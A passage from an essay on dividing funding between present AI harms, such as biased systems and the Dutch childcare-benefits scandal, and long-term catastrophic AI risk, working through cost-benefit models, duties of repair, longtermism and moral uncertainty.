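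Advertisements for academic posts show whether universities began to ask for specialists in AI safety where they used to ask for specialists in technology ethics. Shortlists show whether the two kinds of candidate compete for the same jobs. If alignment researchers usually compete with machine-learning engineers for posts in computer science, and scholars of discrimination usually compete with other lawyers and sociologists, growth in one field takes few posts from the other. Crowding out is most likely to show up in a philosophy department with one post in the ethics of AI. A few dozen departments could supply their advertisements and shortlists in an afternoon.

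## What does a cost-benefit comparison recommend?

When two kinds of work do compete for the same money, a funder can try to calculate which would do more good with it. Effective altruists usually ask how important, tractable and neglected each problem is. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed this scheme around 2013 at the grantmaking project that became Coefficient Giving.

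### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Importance is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is how much of the problem additional work would solve, and neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives relative to its size. A more exact version appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a charity that gives careers advice. It defines the factors so that they multiply to marginal value:

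good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

Suppose that solving a problem would save 100,000 lives, and that doubling the $50 million now spent on it would solve 2% of it. The extra $50 million would save 2,000 lives, at $25,000 each. If the field already had $500 million and doubling that would also solve 2%, saving each life would cost $250,000.

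Neglectedness is a reason to work on a problem only because returns usually diminish. But some problems are neglected because people tried them and made no progress. And if nobody works on a problem, the formula breaks down, because any sum is an infinite percentage increase on zero.

The formula is also true by definition, so a funder can't learn more from it than from the three estimates. It is useful when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. A funder can usually find out roughly what a field spends. It is much harder to estimate what share of the loss-of-control problem a doubled budget would solve, and it isn't obvious what "solving" surveillance would mean.

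### When to stop moving money

A funder who wants to do the most good should keep moving money to the field where the next dollar does more good, until it does equal good in both.

Applying this rule requires an assumption about how quickly returns diminish. A common one is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of a field's resources does the same amount of good, whether from 10 units to 20 or from 100 to 200. Let N be the resources for present harms, L the resources for long-term risk, and w the weight of present harms relative to long-term risk. The total good is then w × log N + log L. The next unit does w/N of good if spent on present harms and 1/L if spent on long-term risk. These are equal when N/L = w, so the best split gives present harms w times the total resources of long-term risk.

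Suppose present harms already receive 60 units and long-term risk 20, and a funder has 20 more. With equal weights, the ideal split of the 100 units would be 50 each. The funder can't take back the 60 units that others have given, so all 20 go to long-term risk. If present harms have three times the weight, the ideal split is 75 and 25, so 15 units go to present harms and 5 to long-term risk.

| Weight of present harms, with long-term risk at 1 | To present harms | To long-term risk | Final totals |
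|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 60 and 40 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 20 | 60 and 40 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 66.7 and 33.3 |
| 3 | 15 | 5 | 75 and 25 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 80 and 20 |

The weights combine importance with tractability, so they don't measure only how bad the harms are. A weight of 3 means that doubling the work on present harms would do three times as much good as doubling the work on long-term risk. Someone could think extinction far worse than discrimination and still arrive at 3 if she thought more research would barely reduce the chance of extinction.

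The recommendation changes completely between weights of 1.5 and 4, and few funders could say with confidence where in that range they stand. But a funder who chooses the wrong weight can still do most of the possible good. If the true weights are equal and the funder gives 15 units to present harms, the money does 64% of the good it could have done. If present harms weigh three times as much and the funder gives everything to long-term risk, it does 78%.

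In the example, present harms start with three times as much money as long-term risk. Among the large foundations, long-term risk has more money, since Coefficient's expected commitments for 2026 are about ten times Humanity AI's yearly average. If each field had only those sums, the next dollar would do more good on present harms, unless doubling the budget for long-term risk would do more than ten times as much good as doubling the budget for present harms.

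*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Coefficient alone now expects to commit 20 times that in a year. If returns are logarithmic, a dollar would now do about a twentieth of the good it did in 2020, unless the work has since become more urgent or more tractable. Many researchers on the long-term side think it has become both, and they may be right, but they can no longer argue from neglectedness as they did in 2020.

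### What would living people pay?

The rule needs an estimate of what reducing the risk is worth. Economists have tried to estimate this by treating extinction like other causes of death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States accepted a loss of nearly 4% of its GDP in response. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

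In Jones's model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. After about ten years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. She should keep spending on safety until another dollar would do her as much good if she spent it on consumption.

For his baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk if nobody spends anything. Money could remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best share of GDP to spend each year then comes out at 15.8%, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also changed the assumptions one at a time:

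| Assumption | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Five years until the danger instead of ten | 16.9% |
| Twenty years until the danger | 10.2% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0 to 2% along with the other main assumptions. The average best share was 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of all runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

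Of these figures, only those in the last row of the table include any value for people not yet born. Jones therefore concludes that one needn't be a longtermist to support large spending on AI risk. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he put the minimum spending at 1% of American GDP, more than $310 billion a year, and said "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now."

However, the baseline result is inconsistent with his own figures. GDP per head is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. That spending reduces each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to count the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If it counted the cost of all ten years, the first dollar in the baseline would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety,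 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

Under Jones's other baseline assumptions, the first dollar would break even at a risk of about 2.5% and buy about two dollars' worth of safety at 5%. The correction also makes future generations matter more to the result than Jones thought. He includes them by tripling the value of survival, which would raise the return at a 1% risk from 40 cents to about $1.25. So the case for spending may depend on caring about future people if the risk is around 1%, but not if it is 5%.

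### A planner who would give up a tenth of consumption

Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question about AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Their title uses the informal name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparable. They calculate it from four other probabilities:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that such AI arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the important decisions. p₃ is the chance that its goals are harmful from the start, and p₄ is the chance that, if they aren't, nobody can correct them when they later go wrong. Setting all four to 50% gives a p(doom) of 19%. Growiec and Prettner say their values for these probabilities are rough guesses.

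They then imagine a benevolent planner deciding for humanity after an AI takeover. The planner can give up a fixed share of consumption every year, forever, to make sure the AI stays safe. If there were a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption to remove both risks. With future welfare discounted at 3% a year and an economy growing at 30%, the share would be 25%. If the chance of immediate extinction were 10%, with no later danger, the share would be 87.5%.

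These shares seem less extraordinary given how fast the imagined economy grows. If consumption rises by 30% a year, a society that gives up a quarter of it is only about a year behind where it would otherwise have been. Giving up 87.5% puts it about seven years behind. The payments also begin at the takeover and come out of the wealth the AI produces, whereas someone has to fund safety research before then, from a much smaller economy. Both 1% risks assume that the takeover has happened, so anyone who doubts that it will should be willing to pay less today.

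The results also depend heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner's estimate of at least 10% assumes that this happens fairly slowly. Under that assumption, the planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction in exchange for 30% growth, compared with at most 0.28% under the faster decline they consider more realistic. They used the slower decline because it gives the lowest willingness to pay. That is a reasonable way to be cautious, but it is hard to trust spending advice from a planner who would accept such a high risk of extinction.

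### Why this doesn't give the value of the next grant

Willingness to pay to remove a risk is different from the value of an attempt to reduce it. A homeowner might pay $5,000 to be certain that her house would never burn down, but she can't decide from that figure alone whether to buy a second smoke alarm.

A $1 billion research programme that lowered the risk of extinction by one chance in 100,000 would be worth $34 billion to Americans alone, counting 340 million people at $10 million per life. If it lowered the risk by one chance in 100 million, it would be worth $34 million to them, about 3% of its cost. People who agree on the size of the danger and the value of a life could still disagree about how much the programme would lower the risk.

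Jones's assumption about effectiveness doesn't help much here because it describes the effect of spending a whole year's American GDP, some 30,000 times the cost of the programme. His curve also makes the first billion dollars hardly more productive than the hundredth. If returns are closer to logarithmic, the first few billions do far more good than his model implies, and he could be right that the world spends too little even though his calculation doesn't show it. A funder needs to know the shape of the curve at low levels of spending, and both models simply assume one.

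Neither model compares long-term risk research with near-term ethics. Both weigh safety spending against ordinary consumption, so even a flawless version would show only that society should consume less and spend more on safety, not that the money should come from audits of hiring software. If audits also do more good than ordinary consumption, the budgets for safety and audits should both grow.

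### Guesses, tiny chances and side effects

Growiec and Prettner list published estimates of p(doom) that run from below 0.01% to above 95%, so a cost-benefit calculation can support almost any budget, depending on which estimate it uses. Defenders of the method reply that a funder who refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide how much to spend, and that decision implies an estimate. This is true, and a funder can usefully calculate how high the risk would have to be for a grant to be worth making. But if that threshold falls in the middle of the experts' range, the calculation doesn't show whether to make the grant.

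The problem gets worse when the stakes are vast. Suppose a funder counts a quadrillion possible future people. A grant with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them is then worth 1,000 lives in expectation, more than most audits could save. If the true chance is one in a quadrillion, the grant is worth one life. No experiment could distinguish between these two probabilities, so the money would go to the applicant who made the boldest claims about the future.

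Defenders of spending on long-term risk can answer that a 1% risk of extinction is far larger than one in a trillion, and that societies routinely insure against smaller dangers. This is a good answer to someone who dismisses the whole subject, but the difference one grant makes to the risk may still be tiny. Vaccination campaigns also reduce each person's risk by a small amount, but researchers can measure that reduction by comparing cases among people who did and didn't get the vaccine, which they can't do for extinction.

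Safety research may also speed up AI development. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes the model easier to direct, but also a better product. A hypothetical project would lower the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9.8% if it did not change when advanced AI arrives. If each lost month of preparation adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, bringing advanced AI forward by one month would cancel half the benefit, and bringing it forward by three months would raise the risk to 10.1%. A funder could favour work with little commercial use, such as tests for dangerous behaviour, but would have to give up some promising research.

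Some losses are also hard to price. A value of $10 million per life covers the deaths in an extinction but not the loss of every language, family and unfinished project. The harm from constant surveillance is no easier to price, since many of the people under it never find out how it affected them.

### The same questions about an audit

The harms that near-term work addresses are easier to measure because they are already happening, but a grant's effect on those harms may still be hard to measure. For example, ProPublica's investigation of risk-scoring software documented the harm to black defendants. Measuring what the investigation achieved would require finding out how many courts changed their practice and whether defendants were better off as a result.

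Suppose a $500,000 grant pays for an audit of a hiring tool that wrongly rejects 3,000 people a year. The auditors have a 50% chance of getting access to the tool. If they get access, they have a 40% chance of finding the fault, and if they find it, the company has a 30% chance of fixing it, so the grant has a 6% chance of success. If the company would otherwise have used the faulty tool for three more years, the audit prevents 540 wrongful rejections on average, at a cost of about $930 each.

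That may be excellent value, but the three percentages are guesses, just like any estimate of p(doom). Because the work is near-term, though, someone can check them. A foundation that paid for 50 audits could find out within a few years how many led to a repair. If it has never looked, it has no better evidence for its grants than a funder of alignment research has, and it has less excuse because it could have checked. Some long-term work allows similar checks, since researchers can test whether a method for controlling AI agents works on today's agents.

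The audit also shows how cost-benefit analysis can leave out the main reason for a project. If the company has a fixed number of vacancies, hiring a wrongly rejected applicant means that somebody else doesn't get the job, so a simple calculation finds almost no benefit beyond slightly better hires. Most people would still say that the audit had put right a wrong. An analyst can assign a value to fair treatment, but that value then decides the result, and it comes from a moral judgement about what victims of discrimination are owed.

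Near-term work can have bad side effects too. An audit that finds nothing wrong may help a company sell its product more widely. Making facial recognition equally accurate for every ethnic group removes one injustice, but it may also remove a city's main reason not to buy the technology. If funders count it against safety research when it speeds up AI development, they should also count side effects like these against near-term work.

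### Spend now or later?

A funder who invests $1 million at 5% a year instead of funding research now will have $1.28 million after five years. But if there is a 10% chance each year that it becomes too late for the research to help, the money has only a 59% chance of still being useful then, and its expected value falls to about $750,000. Waiting is then better only if research in five years' time will do at least a third more good per dollar.

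Money for long-term risk research might do more good later, because researchers would have more advanced systems to study. But if Anthropic's shareholders give as much as they have promised, the field could have far more money in a few years. With logarithmic returns, a dollar spent when the field has $1 billion a year does three times as much good as one spent when it has $3 billion, provided the early work is still relevant. The deadline and the expected increase in funding are therefore both reasons to spend on long-term risk soon.

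Delaying work on present harms also does damage. If the hiring tool stays in use for five more years, it will wrongly reject 15,000 people, and later research can't undo those rejections. An audit may be less worthwhile, though, if the company plans to replace the tool next year, because the findings may arrive too late to help anyone.

A shorter deadline should raise the annual rate of spending on long-term risk, though by how much is uncertain. In Jones's figures, the best annual share rises only from 15.8% to 16.9% when the danger is five years away instead of ten. The accounting problem affects this result too. If we count the full cost, the total worth spending hardly depends on the deadline, so halving the time roughly doubles the annual rate. That doubling assumes researchers can do two years' work in one if spending doubles, which is doubtful when each experiment depends on the results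 of the last.

The most detailed study of timing concerns computing power, which money can't always buy quickly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company during the 18 months in which its systems go from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. At first the company uses 50% of its computing power to make its AI more capable, 5% to research safety and 45% to serve customers. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. A regulator can demand more safety research as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the period.

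If the company devotes a constant share of its computing power to safety, the regulator can raise that share to almost 15%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 58%. If the company instead starts with more than a third and reduces the share to 5% by the halfway point, the chance falls to 51%, with the same loss to customers. Early safety research does more good because its discoveries reduce every later danger. Customers also lose less from it, because the company has less computing power and weaker models to offer them at the start.

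Gan assumes that safety research works, so the fall from 75% to 51% isn't evidence that it does. He sets its effectiveness to match a judgement that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40%. The argument for starting early is more robust. It could fail if safety research became more productive as AI improved, but in Gan's model its productivity would have to more than triple during the 18 months. That might happen if researchers can learn little until the most advanced systems exist.

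Gan also considers safety research that speeds up AI development. A regulator who sets a fixed rule without knowing whether the research has this effect could face a chance of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than a regulator who knew. When safety research has no such effect, not knowing how productive it is raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 points. In this model, finding out which safety projects speed up AI development is therefore far more valuable than measuring precisely how productive they are.

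In Gan's model, the extra computing power comes from customers or from research that makes AI more capable, not from near-term ethics. Which loss is smaller depends mainly on how much customers would gain if the company finished developing its AI sooner. With his other assumptions unchanged, taking the computing power from capability research loses less whenever that research uses more than 64% of the company's total. By Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and some safety work, so the share for capability research could be below 64%.

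## Do people already harmed have a prior claim?

Some people think that someone whom an AI system has already wronged has a claim that comes before the claims of people who might suffer later. A cost-benefit calculation leaves out who caused a harm and whether the victims are still waiting for an apology, but they think both should matter. Their several arguments for giving present victims priority support quite different kinds of spending.

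### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly demanded that parents repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. It used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model helped choose whom to check, but officials and strict rules caused much of the harm, so this is only partly an AI harm. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) lists the signs that officials were biased against a parent, including stopping the benefit without looking at the individual case and refusing it over the slightest irregularity.

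Palmen (2026), the state secretary in charge of redress, gives the official figures in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*. By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims. Each of these parents gets at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400. The formula allows 25% of the amount a parent lost as compensation for material damage, plus €500 for every six months the trouble lasted.

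By 2026, just over €1.7 billion had been paid in compensation, according to official answers to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The government has reserved €11.7 billion for the whole operation, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Alle aanmeldingen gedupeerden toeslagenschandaal beoordeeld*. The operation also deals with parents' debts and offers them practical help.

### Who is worst off?

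Many philosophers think that helping people matters more the worse off they are. They would help the person whose life was going worse even if a better-off person would gain just as much well-being. This view is separate from the fact that €500 is more useful to a poor family than to a rich one.

Some of the Dutch parents were very badly off. *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, in De Dagelijkse Standaard, describes a mother whose wages the authorities began to seize in 2017, leaving her €1,359 a month out of about €3,718 before tax. She told a court that she had lost her home twice because of the debts, and the state did not dispute this. The authorities also took some of the parents' children into care. A government letter, 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), describes state interventions that piled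 up, starting with the wrongful demands for money.

However, priority for the worst off doesn't always favour near-term AI ethics. Many people are poorer than the Dutch parents, and a donor who took the principle seriously might buy malaria nets instead of funding any AI work. Victims of bias also aren't always among the worst off. An applicant unjustly rejected for a well-paid job may still be richer than most of her neighbours.

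Advocates of work on catastrophic risk can also use the principle. In a pandemic engineered with the help of AI, a lawyer could work from home and live on savings, while a care worker would have to go in. People who are badly off now may be the least protected in any catastrophe short of extinction. This is a good argument for defences against pathogens, but a weaker one for research on extinction alone, because extinction would kill better-off people too.

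### Victims with names

People usually give more to rescue a victim they can identify than to prevent deaths among people nobody can identify in advance. A mining town may spend a fortune to save one trapped miner but refuse to buy equipment that would save several over the next decade. The trapped miner is an identified victim, and the others are statistical victims. Economists often call the preference for identified victims a bias.

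There is a better reason than sentiment to rescue a trapped miner rather than buy safety equipment for his colleagues. He will almost certainly die if nobody acts, whereas each colleague faces only a small risk without the equipment, so he has the stronger complaint. But this reason depends on how much one person stands to lose, not on whether we know who that person is.

In the Netherlands, finding out who the victims were took years. The government did not recognise about 14,740 parents as victims at its first check, but did so later, after a full assessment that included their own accounts. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC claimed that the government had also made the opposite mistake, paying compensation to at least 20,000 parents who were not entitled to it. Palmen calls this incorrect and incomplete. In her July letter she says the postal records show only that the tax authority sent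 a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied. She also refuses to reassess the parents, because reassessment would delay the operation and make them anxious. Her refusal is understandable, but it means nobody will know how many of the 20,000 were victims.

Even research on present AI harms mostly helps statistical victims, people who can't yet be identified. If auditors find a fault in a hiring tool, next year's applicants benefit. The claims of identified victims are therefore a much stronger reason to pay for compensation, lawyers and investigations that find more of the people affected than to create a professorship in algorithmic fairness.

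### The duty to repair

The best argument for a prior claim is that whoever causes harm owes the victim compensation. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window has to pay for it, even if the money would do more good as a gift to a hospital. This duty doesn't depend on the victims being poorer than anyone else or on compensation being good value. The Dutch government accepts the duty, and its case handlers apologise to each recognised parent on its behalf. It could not justify withholding these parents' €30,000 by finding a more cost-effective use for the money.

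The duty to repair falls only on whoever caused the harm, and perhaps on those who profited from it. An American donor who had nothing to do with Dutch benefits owes the parents no repair, although she may choose to help them. The duty also ends once the victims have received what they are owed, while a cause that a donor supports for its value has no such end point.

People often dispute how far the duty extends. The mother who lost her home twice eventually received €197,092, and her three children received €8,000, €6,000 and €8,000 under a separate scheme. The children sued, and a court in The Hague held the state liable to them as well. According to De Dagelijkse Standaard, the childcare benefit rules protect only the parent who applies, so the wrong done to the mother did not by itself make the state liable to her children. But the state must consider children's interests in every decision,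 and it could have foreseen that its demands would harm the whole family. The court treated the case as exceptional, so other children will not automatically win.

A government that lets a company run a dangerous system, knowing what could go wrong, can't later excuse itself by saying that it didn't know who the victims would be. The same reasoning supports preventing foreseeable harm from advanced AI. But it doesn't give possible future victims a claim to repair, because they haven't yet been harmed.

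### Does safety research make victims wait?

Another objection to spending on long-term risk is that it delays justice for people already harmed. Every year of delay adds to the original wrong, and the victims might never get justice, because somebody can always describe a larger future danger. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* cites Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, who wants people to concentrate on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy.

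The Dutch parents have waited too long. Those who lost a job or a home can claim for further damage, and by June 2026 more than 20,000 had done so. In March, about 9,000 were still waiting for one commission, which would have needed another 15 years to reach them all, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). The government asked them to switch to two faster routes and aims to compensate everyone by the end of 2027.

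One of these routes, a foundation called SGH, completes about 300 cases a month but needs to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The other route, an online service, can make an offer within a month, but four out of five parents choose SGH, which takes three times as long. The government is now expected to miss its target, Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* reports.

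Justice for the parents is late, but research on extinction didn't delay it. The €11.7 billion reserved for this scandal is more than ten times the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The parents are waiting for people who can handle their cases, and cancelling every alignment research grant would not provide those people. The objection would be much stronger against a government that moved its auditors from benefits software to testing advanced AI models without replacing them.

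### One chance in a million

Sometimes there is a choice between helping present victims and lowering the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a government can either give guaranteed relief to 5,000 families it has wronged, or pay for a programme that cuts the risk of human extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, the programme saves 8,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations. But each person's chance of survival improves by only one in a million. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so that improvement is worth $10 to each person.

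We can compare the two by assuming that relief is worth a fifth as much to a family as saving a life, and by treating each family as one person.

| | Extinction programme | Relief for 5,000 families |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit, in lives | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit to each recipient, in lives | 0.000001 | 0.2 |

The programme does eight times as much good, so anyone who adds up benefits will choose it. If the government should instead help whoever has the strongest individual objection to being left out, it should choose the families, because a family's objection is 200,000 times as strong as that of any person who loses a one-in-a-million chance.

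Adding up benefits can still favor the families. At the Dutch average of €40,400, relief for all of them would cost about €202 million. If spending that sum on safety research would cut the risk of extinction by less than one in eight million, relief does more good in total. Nobody can measure the effect of safety research that precisely, so a government that adds up benefits could choose either option in good faith.

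Comparing complaints can lead to a conclusion that hardly anyone would accept. Suppose the programme could remove a 10% risk of extinction. Each person would gain a tenth of a life, which is less than the fifth of a life that each family would gain from relief. On a strict version of the view, the government should therefore help 5,000 families and leave everyone on Earth, including those families, with a one-in-ten chance of dying.

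A possible compromise is to count small benefits towards the total only if each is large enough compared with the strongest competing complaint. If the minimum is a tenth of that complaint, the programme counts only if it improves each person's chance of survival by at least two percentage points. An improvement of that size would save 160 million lives in expectation and easily outweigh relief. No single grant is likely to have so large an effect, but the whole field of safety research might. The answer then depends on whether the government judges grants one at a time or the field as a whole, and the compromise doesn't settle which it should do.

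Extinction also differs from ordinary statistical risks. If a vaccine lowered 8 billion people's separate risks of death by one in a million each, it would almost certainly save about 8,000 lives. A programme that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million would have the same expected benefit, but a 999,999 in a million chance of saving nobody. Someone who cares about the people who will in fact lose their lives has a strong reason to pay for the vaccine and a weaker one for the programme.

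### Adding the people who come later

The case for the programme looks far stronger if future people count as much as living ones. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, point out that if humanity lasted only as long as a typical mammal species, it would have more than 200,000 years left. A steady population of 8 billion, living 80 years each, would add 20 trillion people in that time. Improving humanity's chances by one in a million would then be worth 20 million lives, compared with 8,000 if only people alive today count.

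The philosopher David Thorstad, who also makes the distraction claim, has a more technical doubt about such numbers. They assume that if humanity survives the present danger, it will go on to have a long future. But if the risk stays high, something else will probably kill everyone fairly soon. Suppose the risk is the same in every century:

value of cutting this century's risk = size of the cut × people per century ÷ risk per century

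A population of 8 billion with 80-year lives amounts to 10 billion lives per century. If the risk stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect about five centuries once it is sure to survive this one. A one-in-a-million cut in this century's risk is therefore worth 50,000 lives, not 20 million. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one extra century of human life. On this calculation, a high permanent risk makes each cut less valuable, although people who think the danger is very high usually treat that as a reason to spend more.

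Longtermists answer that the present may be unusually dangerous. If the risk falls to 0.1% per century once people have learned to control advanced AI, the same cut is worth about 10 million lives. The risk could fall that far, since well-controlled AI might help prevent other catastrophes. But it would also have to stay that low for hundreds of centuries, and evidence about anything so remote is hard to find. Thorstad's doubt is therefore a good reason to distrust the largest numbers, though it doesn't affect the estimate of 8,000 lives among people alive today.

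If we compare individuals' complaints, the trillions of people who would never exist because of extinction add nothing to the case for preventing it, since someone who never exists has no complaint. But people who will exist whatever happens can be wronged by what governments do now, for example if they are born under a system of surveillance that nobody can remove. Caring equally about future people is therefore a reason to fund some work on today's technology as well as work on extinction.

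### The charge of eugenics

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, object to longtermism's influence on AI more than to its arithmetic. In 2024, they grouped it with six other movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, under the acronym TESCREAL. They argue that these ideas motivate much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They also argue that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes are still widespread among people building AGI. As a result, they say, AI systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while developers talk about "safety" to avoid being held responsible.

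The history can't show that longtermism is false. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed much of modern statistics, were eugenicists, and auditors now use their methods to detect racial discrimination. Determining whether discriminatory attitudes are widespread among AI developers today requires evidence about those developers rather than their intellectual ancestors.

A more damaging part of the criticism, which doesn't depend on eugenics, is that some AI safety donors helped Anthropic join the race for more powerful systems, even though many longtermists want AI companies to slow down. Longtermists can reply that someone else would have built those systems with less care. They may be right, but a donor who relies on that reply should count the faster race as a harm caused by her grant.

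Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop trying to build AGI and work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. Many people who fear extinction would welcome that. It would not have been enough for the Dutch parents, because scoring benefit applications is already a very well-defined task. They lacked an official who would read their files before stopping their payments.

### What a donor, a research council and a scholar owe

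In *Summary*, Thornley separates two claims in Greaves and MacAskill's paper, one about what makes an action valuable and one about what people ought to do. Someone could accept the first without the second, agreeing that effects on the far future matter most but still thinking the Dutch state must pay its victims first. Greaves and MacAskill's argument from value to duty leaves some room for this view, since it applies when the stakes are very high and no serious moral constraint rules the action out. A debt to people one has wronged looks like such a constraint, though not everyone owes such a debt.

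A private donor with no connection to the harm is free to give to work on either present harms or long-term risk. But if a donor made her fortune from shares in an AI company, the people that company has harmed have a claim on her, at least if the company itself doesn't compensate them. She should make sure they are paid before she counts the rest of her giving as generosity. After that she may give everything to long-term research, since she doesn't owe the money to victims of other companies.

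A public research council has less freedom because it spends taxes, including those paid by citizens the state has wronged. Compensating them isn't its job, and in the Netherlands the money for the parents comes from elsewhere in the budget. But repairing a wrong includes making sure it doesn't happen again, which is a good reason for a Dutch council to fund research on how government software selects people for checks. One per cent of the €11.7 billion would be €117 million, enough for a substantial programme. The state must also protect the same citizens from future catastrophes, so the council's duty to victims doesn't justify spending nothing on preventing those.

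Scholars have the most freedom. A mathematician who could do excellent work on alignment and mediocre work on discrimination doesn't wrong the Dutch parents by choosing alignment, just as a historian doesn't wrong them by studying Rome. She would have different duties if she had helped design the risk model, or if she had built her career on interviews with the parents and promised them her research would help.

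A university that hires one of the two finalists falls somewhere between the council and the scholar in what it owes people already harmed. If it had sold the software that wronged them, it would have to compensate them directly, and appointing the discrimination scholar would not meet that obligation.

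## How should a budget be split when those deciding disagree?

Even a foundation that has wronged nobody may have a board that can't agree. Suppose it has 100 units of money for AI, and six of its ten board members think present harms should come first while four think long-term risk should. They have all heard the arguments about cost, repair and future generations, and nobody has changed sides. A single donor can be in the same position if she thinks there is a 60% chance that people already harmed come first and a 40% chance that preventing extinction does. Philosophers call her uncertainty moral uncertainty, and most of the procedures they have proposed for it would also work for a divided board.

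If the board voted and gave all 100 units to the winner, the result would depend on how the options were grouped. Present harms would win a vote between the two causes. But if two of the near-term members voted for work on discrimination, two for surveillance and two for workers' rights, the long-term members would win everything with four votes. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes the same problem for someone who is 90% sure of utilitarianism and 10% sure of egoism. If she divides utilitarianism into ten equally plausible versions, each gets 9%, and egoism becomes her favourite theory.

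### Adding up value across moral views

A more ambitious procedure treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts. For each option, the board multiplies its value under each moral view by the probability that the view is right, then adds up the results. It picks the option with the highest total. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this procedure in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), arguing that expected value is the standard way to handle uncertain facts and so should also be the standard for uncertain values.

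Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, work through a donation with the same 60–40 division as the board's. On each view, a unit spent on the favoured cause does five times as much good as a unit spent on the other. If d units go to present harms, the expected value is:

0.6 × (5d + 100 − d) + 0.4 × (d + 5 × (100 − d)) = 260 + 0.8d

The total is highest when d is 100, so present harms get everything, just as in the vote.

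Suppose the long-term members add that extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, so every value on their view should count a million times as much. The whole budget then goes to long-term risk, even if the board gives that view only a two-in-a-million chance of being right. Diminishing returns hardly change this. If every doubling of a cause's money does the same amount of good, and each view values only its own cause, the best split without the multiplier is 60 units for present harms and 40 for long-term risk. Multiplying the long-term stakes by 1,000 cuts the amount for present harms to 0.15 units.

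Critics call this fanaticism. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who is nearly certain that she should buy malaria nets, but has heard of an Against Hell Foundation that reliably converts people to a religion she thinks is almost certainly false. If saving a soul would be vastly more valuable than saving a life, she must fund the conversions. Researchers who study long-term AI risk can fairly reply that the evidence for danger from AI is much better than the evidence for hell, but large enough stakes would outweigh that difference.

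Avoiding fanaticism also has drawbacks. Newberry and Ord cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's result that any rule for handling uncertainty must have one of three faults. Either it is reckless in the way fanatical rules are, or it is so timid that it rejects enormous gains to avoid slightly worse odds, or it ranks options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

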